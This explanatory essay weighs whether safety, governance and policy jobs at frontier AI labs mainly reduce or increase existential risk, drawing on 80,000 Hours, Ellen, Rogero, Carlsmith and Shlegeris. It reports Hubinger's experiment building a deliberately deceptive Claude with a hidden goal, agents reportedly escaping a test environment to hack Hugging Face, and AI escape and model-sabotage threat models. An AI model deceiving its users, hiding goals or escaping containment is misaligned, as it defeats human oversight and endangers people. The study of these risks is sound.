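# Do policy and technical research jobs at leading AI labs mainly reduce or mainly increase existential risk?

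## The claim in dispute and the jobs it covers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train the most capable general AI models, with a few other companies close behind. People in the field call them labs, although they are commercial firms. Several employ people whose stated job is to keep the technology from causing a catastrophe. Since 2023, people have argued about whether those employees make a catastrophe less likely or more likely. Much of the argument goes back to 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). 80,000 Hours advises people who want their work to do as much good as possible, and its job board lists openings at labs.

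Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The usual worry is that a lab builds systems that outperform people at nearly everything, that the systems turn out to pursue goals nobody chose, and that by then nobody can switch them off. Nobody knows how likely this is, and the estimates given here are guesses, though considered ones. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, a figure that Rob Wiblin compares with the company's conduct in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026). Both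 sides of the dispute take the risk to be large, so a reader who thinks it is close to zero will find most of the dispute pointless.

Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more, such as by training larger models on more data, improving their architecture or designing better hardware. Safety work tries to keep the systems from doing grave harm, and its best-known branch, alignment research, tries to make them pursue what their developers or users intend. In practice the two overlap, and 80,000 Hours called the distinction "extremely fuzzy" in 2023. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which workers judge a model's answers and the lab trains a second model to predict their preferences, then uses it to train the first. This makes models both easier to control and more useful, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that it has arguably sped up the whole field.

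The sooner dangerously capable AI systems exist, the less time people will have had to prepare for them. In this debate, "acceleration" means bringing that date forward. The same job can therefore lower existential risk, for example by catching a flaw before a release, and also raise it by making the lab's models more useful, which attracts money for the next ones. A job mainly reduces risk if the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it adds, compared with what would have happened if the person had turned it down.

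### Four groups of jobs

Technical safety research is the most familiar kind of safety job. In July 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a project by Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic, who was trying to build a version of the company's model Claude that would lie on purpose. Its public goal would be to give helpful answers, while its goal hidden from the user would be to write the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether reinforcement learning from human feedback would remove the deception. Security work belongs in this group too. Security staff try to stop thieves from getting a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how it behaves, because anyone who has them can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

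Internal governance staff write or apply the lab's own rules. In the summer of 2023 Anthropic created a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for each dangerous capability. Governance staff draft these frameworks, write the risk reports and advise on whether a model can be released. Revisions can also loosen the rules. Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

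Public policy staff research, advise on or lobby for laws and government action on the lab's behalf. A recent example is the draft federal AI bill that Anthropic privately circulated in autumn 2026. According to Wiblin, the bill would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally signed off on a detailed case and took it to a single federal court. The draft would also have barred US states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans. Wiblin thought it a bad bill, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs defended it at length.

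The other jobs, which are the great majority at labs, involve scaling up models, building products, selling them, raising money, running the office and talking to the press. Some of these jobs have the word "safety" in the advertisement. After its agents escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, OpenAI advertised for people to communicate its safety work to the public, as Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported. One listing was for somebody to find "the narrative thread" in technical safety work. The person in that communications job does not test models, guard weights or decide on releases.

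The dispute concerns jobs in technical safety research, internal governance and public policy. Ordinary lab jobs are less disputed, since even 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid them unless they trust the company's leadership a great deal. The line between the two groups is not always clear, and the work a person does is a better guide than the job title. 80,000 Hours once removed a post on a "human data team" from its job board because the work looked more like capabilities work than the original advertisement had suggested. It has also heard of labs encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to apply for other ones. An operations manager who keeps a safety team running, meanwhile, may do more for safety than the job title suggests.

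### The wording of the claim and its revisions

In its June 2023 review, 80,000 Hours gave the recommendation "it's complicated". It wrote that, as far as it could tell, leading labs had many roles where "the primary effects of the roles could be to reduce risks". It named safety research and engineering, information security, and jobs developing internal policies or working out what the lab should lobby for. It also guessed that many of the top labs would lobby for things that reduce existential risk.

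The claim was modest, since "could be" gives no specific number, and so was the evidence. 80,000 Hours rated its own investigation as medium-depth and had run two surveys of people it considered experts. In one, it asked 22 people whether to be open to jobs that advance capabilities, and the 11 who answered held a range of views. The claim about safety jobs therefore rested on informed opinion and an argument about what such jobs are for, rather than on a record of what lab staff had achieved. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in the company.

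The most direct objection came in February 2024, when Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that a technical safety researcher who joins DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm in expectation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which these companies are trying to build.) In the discussion below the post, Ellen quoted the "primary effects" sentence and rejected it for both kinds of job. For technical jobs, he pointed to the reasons in his post, including that safety findings feed into products. For policy jobs, he answered the guess about lobbying by saying that AI companies should be expected to lobby as technology companies do everywhere, for open markets and against restrictions on themselves. He made no separate argument there about the people who write a lab's internal rules.

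Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, answered that 80,000 Hours disagreed. He went further than the disputed sentence, writing that a lab job unrelated to safety could be the best career step for some readers. This claim is about skills and connections that somebody might use later, elsewhere. It can be true of a job whose direct effect is harmful, so it does not help settle how safety jobs affect existential risk.

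The two original positions are only partly opposed. The "many roles could" claim would still hold if most safety jobs did harm, as long as a fair number did good. Ellen's "in expectation" refers to an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, which can be negative even if the typical researcher harms nobody. A single excellent or disastrous job therefore refutes neither position, but evidence about a whole kind of job, at labs as they actually behave, would bear on both.

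80,000 Hours revised its text twice in 2024. The May version, *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, mostly replaced the word "labs" with "companies" and did not change the claim. The August revision was more substantial. Arden Koehler (2024), in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, attributed it to events of the intervening year, which had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. The new text focuses on OpenAI, where the board had tried and failed to remove the chief executive and senior safety staff had left.

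80,000 Hours made several changes at once. In the list of advantages, it changed "many roles" with a high potential for reducing risk to "some roles", although the summary above the list still said that "many could be (or lead to)" highly impactful ways of reducing the chances of a catastrophe. It removed the "primary effects" sentence. It now wrote that "the overwhelming majority of roles" at these companies seem likely to speed up progress towards the systems the companies aim to build, and that this might be the main effect of such work. It no longer listed the possibility of shaping a lab's approach to governance and security as an advantage, and it said that influencing the company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. It added to the drawbacks that money and colleagues can sway a person's judgement.

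The organisation kept its position on safety research, security and internal rules. It singled out these jobs, along with some governance research and advocacy, as aimed at the biggest sources of risk, and wrote that where they do add to acceleration they "often have larger risk-reducing effects". It became more guarded about public policy jobs. It dropped its guess about what labs would lobby for, and said in a footnote that governance staff often do useful work, but that companies were helping to shape rules for themselves and their competitors. Its position changed most on all the other jobs at the lab.

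The review has not been rewritten a second time. In September 2026 it still listed August 2024 as its last substantial update, with only small edits since, and its ranking of the leading companies was still as of "summer 2024". 80,000 Hours has updated its message to lab employees elsewhere. On a newer page, *What should you do next?*, it tells them they have expertise and influence "that may disappear soon". In November 2026 Luisa Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, reported the view of Claire Zabel, who works for 80,000 Hours' largest funder, that how lab employees use their voice might matter more than anything else they do at the lab. This case for working at a lab differs from the one made in 2023, which was based on what the job itself accomplishes.

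The question became more urgent in 2026 because the labs came closer to handing AI development over to their own models. Rodriguez argues that this could leave employees only a year or so to make a difference. The Hugging Face attack and a public resignation at Anthropic alarmed many lab employees, according to *The Curve Bends You*, the blogger Zvi's report from a conference that autumn. OpenAI also fired three of its safety researchers.

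### The lab, the job and the person

There are three separate questions: whether a lab is good for the world, whether a particular job there is good for the world, and whether a given person should take that job. People on both sides often use evidence about one to answer another.

Much of this argument has taken place on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a comment on the 2023 review there, one person compared joining a lab to joining an oil company, or to joining the Manhattan Project after a physicist had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 10%. Someone replied that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company, might substantially reduce existential risk. Both points are about the lab as a whole, so they don't settle whether a particular job there, such as a security engineer's work guarding the model weights, does any good. 80,000 Hours guesses that guarding the weights does good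 however irresponsible the company is, but that communications work does not.

Someone can consistently think that a lab is reckless and that a particular job there is useful. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the document that describes Claude's character. In the post announcing the move, Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology such companies were building had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He may still be wrong about what his job will achieve. Conversely, if a lab were responsible enough to lower the overall risk, its accountants and salespeople would be helping too.

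Critics can still use a lab's failings to argue against working there, but they need a further premise. A later forum post, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, supplies one. It argues that no lab has outlined a workable approach to aligning smarter-than-human AI, and that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds by much. Without the second claim, a bad lab might be where a good researcher is most needed.

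Even a job that reduces risk may suit one person and not another. 80,000 Hours looks for people who understand the risks well, can afford to leave, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. Someone without these traits may do the same job and never object to anything. Someone with a good offer from a government institute or a nonprofit may reduce risk more there. Estimates of consequences also don't settle whether taking a lab job is morally acceptable. MacAskill (2017) argued that people should almost never choose work that directly does serious harm, even when the good it would make possible looks larger. Someone who accepts this could believe that a certain lab job lowers existential risk on balance and still refuse it if it also meant helping to build something dangerous.

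## The case that safety jobs at labs mainly reduce risk

The case for taking a safety job at a lab can hold even if the lab isn't good for the world. It rests on several arguments, and some could be wrong without undermining the others.

### Work aimed at a particular danger

80,000 Hours points to gaps that make an AI catastrophe more likely. Nobody yet has a way to align powerful AI systems that would keep working as the systems grow more capable. The rules that companies and governments rely on may fail to contain the risks, and outsiders could steal or misuse the models. Each job it recommends addresses one of these gaps. "Because some roles specifically target these issues", it argues, a person in one of them can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it.

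An ordinary employee, such as a salesperson, affects existential risk mainly by making the lab more successful, so if the lab does harm, the salesperson adds to it. A security engineer also helps the lab succeed, but makes its models harder to steal, which lowers the risk however well the business does. The targeting argument works only if the targeted danger is a real part of existential risk, the work reduces that danger, and the reduction outweighs any harm the person does by helping the lab succeed.

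80,000 Hours relies mostly on its own judgement for this last premise. It thinks safety jobs are less likely than other lab jobs to speed up progress, and that some might slow it. It says only that it would "guess" a lot of alignment research reduces risk on net, and adds that people disagree sharply about which research does.

The argument is strongest for security. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the theft of a model's weights would also leave the lab little chance to slow down if the risks became frightening. Karnofsky had joined Anthropic about six months earlier to advise it on risks from advanced AI. He had come to think that sabotage might matter even more than theft, because an intruder could tamper with a model so that it secretly served someone else. Much of the work to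 prevent such attacks is dull. For example, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a file as large as a model's weights.

A security engineer can do all this under managers who don't believe in AI takeover, since any company wants to protect its most valuable property. For the same reason, though, the lab would probably have hired someone else to do it.

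The argument applies less clearly to rule-writing and policy work, because the benefit depends on what other people decide to do with the work. A person who drafts a safety framework lowers the risk only if managers later follow it. On public policy, 80,000 Hours reports its "impression" that AI companies were instrumental in achievements such as the US executive order on safe AI, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

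### What insiders have that outsiders lack

People can work on the same dangers at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. 80,000 Hours thinks many of them would do better work inside a lab, which can give them stronger models and collaborators, more information, and more compute (the processing power for experiments). Somebody who designs safety procedures there also has access to the people who will have to follow them.

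One claim is that safety researchers can do better research inside labs, and another is that they can get the results used. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, defended the second claim when he spoke to Wiblin in December 2025. He called company safety teams "probably the biggest force" in what actually happens, on a technical level, to make AI systems safe. He said Google's Gemini has to be a single set of weights that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly damage the model's performance on another requirement. Outside researchers can't check for this, so somebody inside has to test a published method against all the other requirements before the company can use it.

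Shah says his team already has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do. It increasingly wants people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", which means more software engineering than it used to. Shah would be expected to rate his own department highly, but he also acknowledged that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. When Wiblin asked what outside research had been most useful to DeepMind, Shah named work by Redwood Research, a nonprofit. His account therefore supports the access argument better for people who apply safety methods than for people who invent them.

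Neel Nanda leads a team at DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models. He used to assume that a safety team could change very little, because a big company would already be doing anything profitable and would block anything else. He told Wiblin in 2025 that he now thinks this is "incredibly wrong". He says employees are busy, many machine learning researchers prefer to fix problems that already exist, and companies generally have nobody whose whole job is to look for missed opportunities. Nanda sees many useful changes that no one would mind and some would welcome, but that would happen very slowly or not at all unless a safety team pushed for them.

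At DeepMind, a few senior people press the rest of the company on safety, and most of Nanda's safety colleagues support them by showing that a method works, reducing its cost or writing the code. Decision-makers find it much easier to accept code that is already written. If this is right, a junior researcher can affect what DeepMind does without winning an argument with its leadership.

Karnofsky thinks a frontier lab can also reduce risk beyond its own models. In his view, it can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can attract recruits by being responsible, which pushes competitors to be responsible too, and it can tell the world how its models behave in tests and in use. He thinks a lab is in a much better position to do these things if it has the most powerful or most popular models. He also warned listeners that he was "not exactly a neutral party", because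 he was married to Anthropic's president. A few years earlier he had doubted that a company could compete at the frontier and still put safety first. By 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, though he acknowledged that this might not last.

The access argument depends on insiders having better models to study, which they have because the lab keeps building them, and critics object to that building. This objection matters little to one applicant, since the lab will have its models whether or not she joins. It matters more for Karnofsky's argument, which only works while the lab keeps competing with other AI developers.

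### Ten worried people in a careless lab

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team for many years. In *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research asked what safety staff could do at a lab that hardly wants them. The piece treats this as a scenario to plan for.

Shlegeris distinguishes several levels of caution at labs. At the most careful level, a lab would want less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment, a standard he doubts competing companies will meet. The lab in his scenario is far below that standard. It is rushed, bad at safety measures, and unwilling to put much effort into them. It occasionally talks about AI risk, but only ten of its people are really concerned that its own systems could turn against it. He finds this scenario "scarily plausible". The leading lab might be careless, or several labs might be about equally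 advanced, in which case at least some of them would very likely be careless.

The ten have roughly the same options as staff at a responsible lab. They can collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make people more willing to act on the danger. They can introduce measures that reduce the chance of an AI escaping or causing some other disaster. They can also do alignment research, in the hope of producing a model that people could hand decisions to with as little worry as possible.

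The ten lack political capital. Shlegeris imagines a company where, as in many startups, staff can largely build what they think is needed, but where the ten must avoid causing so much trouble that firing them becomes easier than letting them carry on. Their measures therefore have to be cheap and very easy for colleagues to comply with. If a measure makes somebody else's work harder, the company will undo it. The ten can build something complicated only if nobody outside the team has to deal with the complexity.

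Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten really thoughtful people could substantially reduce the risk their company poses. "Ten is much better than zero", he writes, and he would like every major developer to have at least some such staff. He gives no example of a team that has substantially reduced a company's risk.

In the comments, people argued about how much compute the ten would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's total. A commenter who had persuaded him to raise the figure started from 1%, because ten people are 1% of a staff of about 1,000 researchers. The commenter thought the team might get more because some of what it wanted to do would also look reasonable for other purposes. Shah started from 1% too, but went down to about 0.3%. He argued that safety staff don't do the most compute-intensive work, and that the company would presumably find their work less useful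 than other researchers' work. He thought a well-chosen group might get 1%. Another commenter pointed out that 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its "superalignment" team, which reportedly never received what it was promised.

Shah didn't think the number mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" a team can do without making anyone's work harder, though he later allowed that one kind of measure might get in the way only a little. He also saw no reason to assume the ten would be well chosen, and thought ten random safety researchers probably wouldn't accomplish much. Someone replied that at least a few of them would need more hustle and political skill than is usual in the field. Other commenters worried that the company might keep its teams apart, or decide that people who fear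 misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them.

Given these objections, Shlegeris can claim only that a few people with unusual skills could reduce the risk at a careless lab. Nanda has a similar view. He wants every frontier lab to have an excellent safety team, but he told Wiblin that many people would have little impact at labs with little interest in safety. He would send those labs people who know how to get things done in an organisation, can work calmly with colleagues they disagree with on important matters, and don't easily drift towards the views around them. He said he finds it hard to resist that drift himself.

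The scenario also affects which lab a person should choose. One commenter, who advises people thinking of leaving AI companies, usually tells them, depending on their skills, to stay if the company has very few safety staff. The commenter thought many people at Anthropic would already try to introduce reasonable safety measures, so one more would add much less.

Nobody in this discussion thinks relying on ten people is a good plan for handling dangerous AI. Later that year, Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked several plans by how much political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading company has only its lead of two to nine months for safety work. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited compute and hardly any support.

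### Why Carlsmith joined a lab he considers dangerous

Joe Carlsmith took his job at Anthropic although he thinks the company may already be taking too much of the field's talent. He considers himself especially well suited to working on the document that describes Claude's character, and thought he could do that work notably better at Anthropic than anywhere else. After years of writing about frontier AI development from a distance, he also wanted to see firsthand how labs do it. He was not confident the decision was right.

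He worries about the double-digit risk and the lack of an adequate plan. He also thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic itself will cause human extinction or disempowerment, or play an important part in it. In his view, the only thing that could justify trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway.

A new employee can consistently believe that a lab increases existential risk and that doing safety research there reduces it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the lab and 22% with it, and that a safety researcher who joins lowers it to 21.9%. The overall risk is still terrible, and the lab still adds 1.9 percentage points to it, but the researcher has reduced it by 0.1 points. The job would be harmful if it instead raised the risk above 22%, for example because the research mainly helped the lab build stronger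 models sooner.

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, but says his decision to work there doesn't depend on that. He concedes that, as a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so a job at a harmful lab is harmful unless the work itself outweighs this. He believes the work does outweigh it for some people he knows, including some at institutions he considers more likely than Anthropic to do harm. His examples at Anthropic are Evan Hubinger, who worked on the deceptive Claude experiment, and Ethan Perez. He bases this judgment on what he calls a "reasonably strong intuition", which carries less weight with readers who don't know these people.

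Carlsmith also raises an objection to his own job. Most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not help much with those. He gives this objection some weight but took the job anyway. It also applies to other safety jobs, since a person can do good work on a problem that contributes little to the total risk.

Another objection is that people who fear AI should work on capability restraint, meaning limiting or halting frontier AI development by agreement, law or enforcement. Labs have strong incentives to resist this, so it is more natural to work for it from outside them. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important, and he would like a version that keeps anyone from developing superintelligence until people understand far better how to do so safely. But many forms of restraint only delay AI development,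 and somebody has to use the delay to learn how to make AI safe. With a very long or indefinite pause, people might manage without such progress for much longer, but he doesn't think they should rely entirely on getting one.

Carlsmith also doubts that outsiders are always better placed to bring about restraint. A lab can show the rest of the industry how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. This is the weaker part of his answer, because he is himself wary of counting on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly hurt its business, as a real limit on frontier AI would. He doesn't know the details of the company's policy work, but suspects that he would push harder for regulation. This problem affects his point about using the time well less, because other people can use a lab's published safety research whatever the lab lobbies for.

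### The premises behind the case

All of these arguments rest on the assumption that the labs will keep building more powerful systems whether or not worried people join them. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if everybody who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he would expect progress to slow only slightly. If he is wrong and their absence would slow the labs a lot, even a very useful safety job might do less good than staying out.

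The employee must also contribute something the lab would otherwise lack, and contribute more than they could elsewhere. Shlegeris's scenario meets the first condition by assumption, since the careless lab has only ten such people, but an applicant to a large safety team can't assume they would meet it.

Most of the case also depends on small improvements that ask little of the company. Shlegeris's ten people can do only what the company barely notices, and Nanda's best opportunities are changes that nobody opposes. Karnofsky is optimistic that a lab can gain very large safety benefits while giving up very little. If he is right, safety staff can remove much of the danger without having to win a serious conflict with their employer. But if the largest dangers require delaying a release for months or giving up a model, good research and ready-made code won't be enough, and the outcome will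 depend on whether managers accept the loss.

Safety jobs differ in how much they depend on the lab's cooperation to reduce risk. Security work needs relatively little, because the lab already wants to protect its weights. For alignment research to help, this lab or another has to apply it to its models, and the safety it adds must at least offset any speedup in building dangerous systems. People who write internal rules need managers to follow them even when that is expensive. The arguments here support public policy jobs the least, because stronger models and more compute are of little use to lobbyists. They need an employer willing to support laws that reduce the risk even when those laws cost it money.

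## The case that they mainly increase risk

People who argue for taking a safety job count the harm the employee prevents. Critics also count what the lab gains from employing her, such as models that work better as products and a reputation for care. Some think these gains add more risk than her work removes, and a few doubt that her work removes much.

### Ellen's four reasons

Remmelt Ellen's February 2024 post was mostly a list of four reasons, which he explained further in the discussions below it.

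Ellen thinks safety researchers at labs can't catch up with the systems they are supposed to make safe. Engineers keep making the models larger and connecting them to more of the outside world, so the number of ways things can interact and go wrong grows very fast. Safety researchers are looking for general methods that would cover all these interactions, a task he considers intractable. He points out that engineers in other industries first decide what a machine is for, who will use it and where, and then make it safe for those uses. He accepts that safety research can make a big difference to a small AI model with one purpose, but doesn't think it can for a model meant to do everything for everybody. He would welcome lab employees who narrowed what the models are for, but doubts that their managers would allow it.

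He also argues that safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work. Methods for inspecting or aligning a model help engineers turn it into a more useful product, and researchers who hear about a dangerous capability may be inspired to build it. Another post, *When is AI safety research harmful*, argues that a company has little reason to release a powerful system that fails disastrously, since nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, and that people won't release a system they expect to kill them. Safety research that fixes the obvious failures but leaves a deeper danger in place could therefore remove the company's reason for holding the system back.

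Ellen thinks competition moves people to work they never signed up for. DeepMind merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, OpenAI set up a company and worked with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and Anthropic told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. When a lab changes direction like this, managers can reassign a safety researcher, who has to comply or lose her job. Ellen had little evidence that this happens to safety staff. He had heard third-hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on Gemini, but said he couldn't confirm it.

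Ellen's last reason is safetywashing, or presenting capabilities work or ordinary business as progress on safety. A lab that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. His examples are the plan to build AI that will align later AI, and the "pretty visualisations" of what goes on inside a model.

### Useless work and harmful work

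One participant objected that two of these reasons, growing complexity and competitive pressure, make a safety job less useful but can't make it harmful. Ellen agreed about complexity. Research that can't succeed has almost no value, but it does no harm beyond taking up somebody's time. His conclusion therefore rests mostly on entanglement and safetywashing.

He put most weight on safetywashing, which he explained by distinguishing how safe a system is from how safe people believe it is. A lab needs investors, customers, staff and the tolerance of regulators, and could lose any of them if people thought its systems were dangerous. If nobody can make these systems safe, a safety team mainly makes the lab look safe. Ellen thinks that restrictions on scaling would reduce the danger, and that fewer people will push for them while the labs appear to have the danger under control.

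The objector accepted that the conclusion would follow if safety teams improved a lab's image much more than its safety, but doubted that they do. Makeshift alignment techniques might hold long enough to get crucial safety research out of AI systems. A team that monitors models for dangerous capabilities might alarm outsiders instead of reassuring them. Investors and regulators also probably can't tell an excellent safety team from a mediocre one, so a lab would lose little of its reputation if good researchers stayed away. Ellen called this last argument fair and said he would think about it. It is a serious problem for his claim, which is about the individual researcher. Outsiders are reassured mostly by the lab having a safety team at all, while the quality of the research depends much more on who is on the team.

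Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these labs worked on safety. Ellen answered that where a safety job is nearly ceremonial, he would prefer the lab to leave it unfilled and admit openly that it was scaling recklessly, though he didn't expect any lab to do so. Somebody else had asked why it would be better for a less worried person to take the job. Ellen wrote, "I'd rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs". He argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending lab jobs and said why, a whole community would realise that it might have to start restricting the labs' work.

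This is an argument for a public campaign. One applicant who quietly turns down an offer sends no such message, and the lab hires the next person on its list. Ellen also said that if employees blew the whistle on bad engineering practices already going on, he would have some hope that safety researchers at labs do more good than harm.

### Rogero's test for a lab

In *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (June 2025), Joe Rogero responds to software engineers who have asked him whether they should take such a job, and he advises all of them against it. Rogero, a former reliability engineer, works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

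Rogero's starting point is that labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. He believes every frontier lab plans to reach superintelligence by having AI systems improve themselves, and he thinks research that doesn't serve this goal is at a disadvantage inside the company. He expects most of the safety work that survives at a lab to help it continue scaling, or give it an excuse to, without solving the hard problems of alignment. He doesn't expect managers to force safety researchers onto capabilities work, which is what Ellen fears.

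One of his examples is scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems too capable for people to check unaided. He argues that this relies on building AIs as good as human researchers before anyone has solved alignment. Tests for dangerous capabilities can also help a lab improve its products, because they give engineers a score to raise.

Rogero thinks all the labs' plans, where they exist, are terrible. He cares more about whether a lab could notice that its efforts were failing and stop scaling until it understood more. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so a lab that can't stop may cross that line without realising it. In 2025 he wrote that every major lab fails this test "miserably", and that people who join one will probably fail it too. He asserts this more than he shows it, since he doesn't go through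 the labs one by one.

Rogero then takes up the best arguments he has heard for joining. He agrees that labs have produced landmark safety research and would like more of it, all else equal. But labs put far more effort into making AI powerful, and he expects them to use any safety finding for that purpose if they can. He thinks their alignment work is too little and too late. An employee who discovers something important may also have signed an agreement that stops her from taking it elsewhere.

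He has some sympathy for the idea of having insiders who can sound the alarm, but thinks labs will probably keep their most sensitive information for senior staff. Some of those people already say in private that they plan to speak out if they see an imminent danger, and a newcomer is unlikely to have better access than they do. Whistleblowers usually get one chance, because the company will keep them away from sensitive research afterwards. They may also wait too long for evidence that would convince an outsider, since he doesn't expect a single obvious moment when things become dangerous.

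Rogero finds it hard to see any case for changing a lab's course from within. An employee would have to reach an influential position without absorbing the company's outlook, then push against its financial interests and survive the backlash long enough to matter. Many safety-focused people at OpenAI left, and he concludes that "this game was already played, and the incentives won". He also doesn't accept that lab jobs are a good way to learn, because the hiring bar is so high that anyone who gets a machine learning research job there can probably already do good research elsewhere.

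Some applicants argue that someone less careful would take the job if they didn't. Rogero replies that they are assuming they won't be much better than the alternative hire at advancing capabilities but will be noticeably better at improving safety. He says they are also assuming that policy work is hopeless. He thinks this last assumption is plainly wrong, because policymakers privately tell him and others that they are worried, and much of the American public wants regulation. He recommends policy and technical governance work at several organisations, including his own employer.

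### A lab without alignment researchers

Commenters asked Rogero how anyone would align an AI if the leading labs had no alignment researchers. They argued that the company that builds the system has to align it, and that it needs someone on staff who understands outside research well enough to apply it. One added that if no lab is on track to solve the problem, that looks like a reason to join. Rohin Shah's account of Gemini supports them, since outsiders can't check how a safety method affects everything else the model has to do.

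Rogero replied that capabilities staff could probably use a finished alignment manual written by outsiders. Without one, he thought a few alignment researchers would make little difference even at Anthropic, which he agreed was trying. He argued that if they advised against training the next model, the company couldn't follow that advice for long, because it would lose its investors to faster competitors. This counters the claim that a lab needs alignment researchers to keep everyone safe, but it doesn't show that another researcher makes things worse.

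A different commenter accused the essay of "selectively applied fatalism", arguing that if labs have even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, raising it to 20.01% would be an incredible achievement for one person. Somebody replied that this depends on how much harm the work does. If nonprofit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving the problem given enough time, a lab employee who brings superintelligence forward might reduce their chances by more than she adds to the lab's.

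The two traced much of their disagreement to what successful alignment research looks like. The first thought it would resemble ordinary training of deep learning models, with close attention to how the training shapes their behaviour, and labs do a lot of that. The second believed that labs only pretend to work on alignment, and doubted that more of the methods that create the danger would remove it. This second person admitted to knowing more about corporate behaviour than about the technical question. Someone who shares the first view has good reason to want researchers inside labs, whatever they think of the companies' motives.

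### The argument from serial time

Expert 3, one of the 11 people whose answers appear in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, gives a reason to doubt that a safety job that slightly speeds up AI is worthwhile as long as it helps alignment more than capabilities. The expert was writing about capabilities work, but the reasoning applies to any job that brings AGI closer.

Some problems take a certain number of years however many people work on them, because each step depends on the one before. The time they need is called serial time. Expert 3 imagines that humanity survives for five years after inventing AGI, and that an alignment problem would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study, or 10 years with one. In the five years after AGI arrives, researchers could solve only half of the problem. The other half would take 10 years without AGI, so they would have to start at least 10 years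 before it arrives. If it arrived nine years after they started, they would have solved only 95% of the problem when the five years ended (9/20 before AGI and 5/10 after).

*A note about differential technological development* argues that research can increase risk even if it advances alignment as well as capabilities. It supposes that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can split 900 of these between them, but the other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for those four problems, even if it also completes the other 900 person-years of work.

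The post objects to alignment research only when it takes years away from the slow problems for work that many people could do quickly later. Much of the safety research at labs studies how current models behave, which is closer to the kind of work that can be divided among many people. Work on the underlying theory is more likely to need long, unbroken effort. Expert 3 makes a similar exception for capabilities advances that unavoidably follow from progress on the slowest alignment problems, provided that the researchers keep those advances private.

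The figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that any alignment problem would take 20 years to solve. If AI systems could do research themselves and cut the 10 years to one, an early start would matter much less. The argument also holds only if somebody is working on the slow problems in the meantime.

It also assumes that hurrying now doesn't lengthen the dangerous period later. A commenter on the same post thought the most important variable might be the time between understanding roughly how to build AGI and facing a strong superintelligence, and guessed that doubling it could be worth 0.5% to 1% of the future's value. Building systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might help, presumably because it would leave less room for a sudden jump.

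How much one researcher speeds up AI progress also matters. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would speed it up by about a six-thousandth. Expert 9 countered that the best researchers account for a large share of progress. Both were discussing capabilities work, and a safety researcher would presumably speed up progress less.

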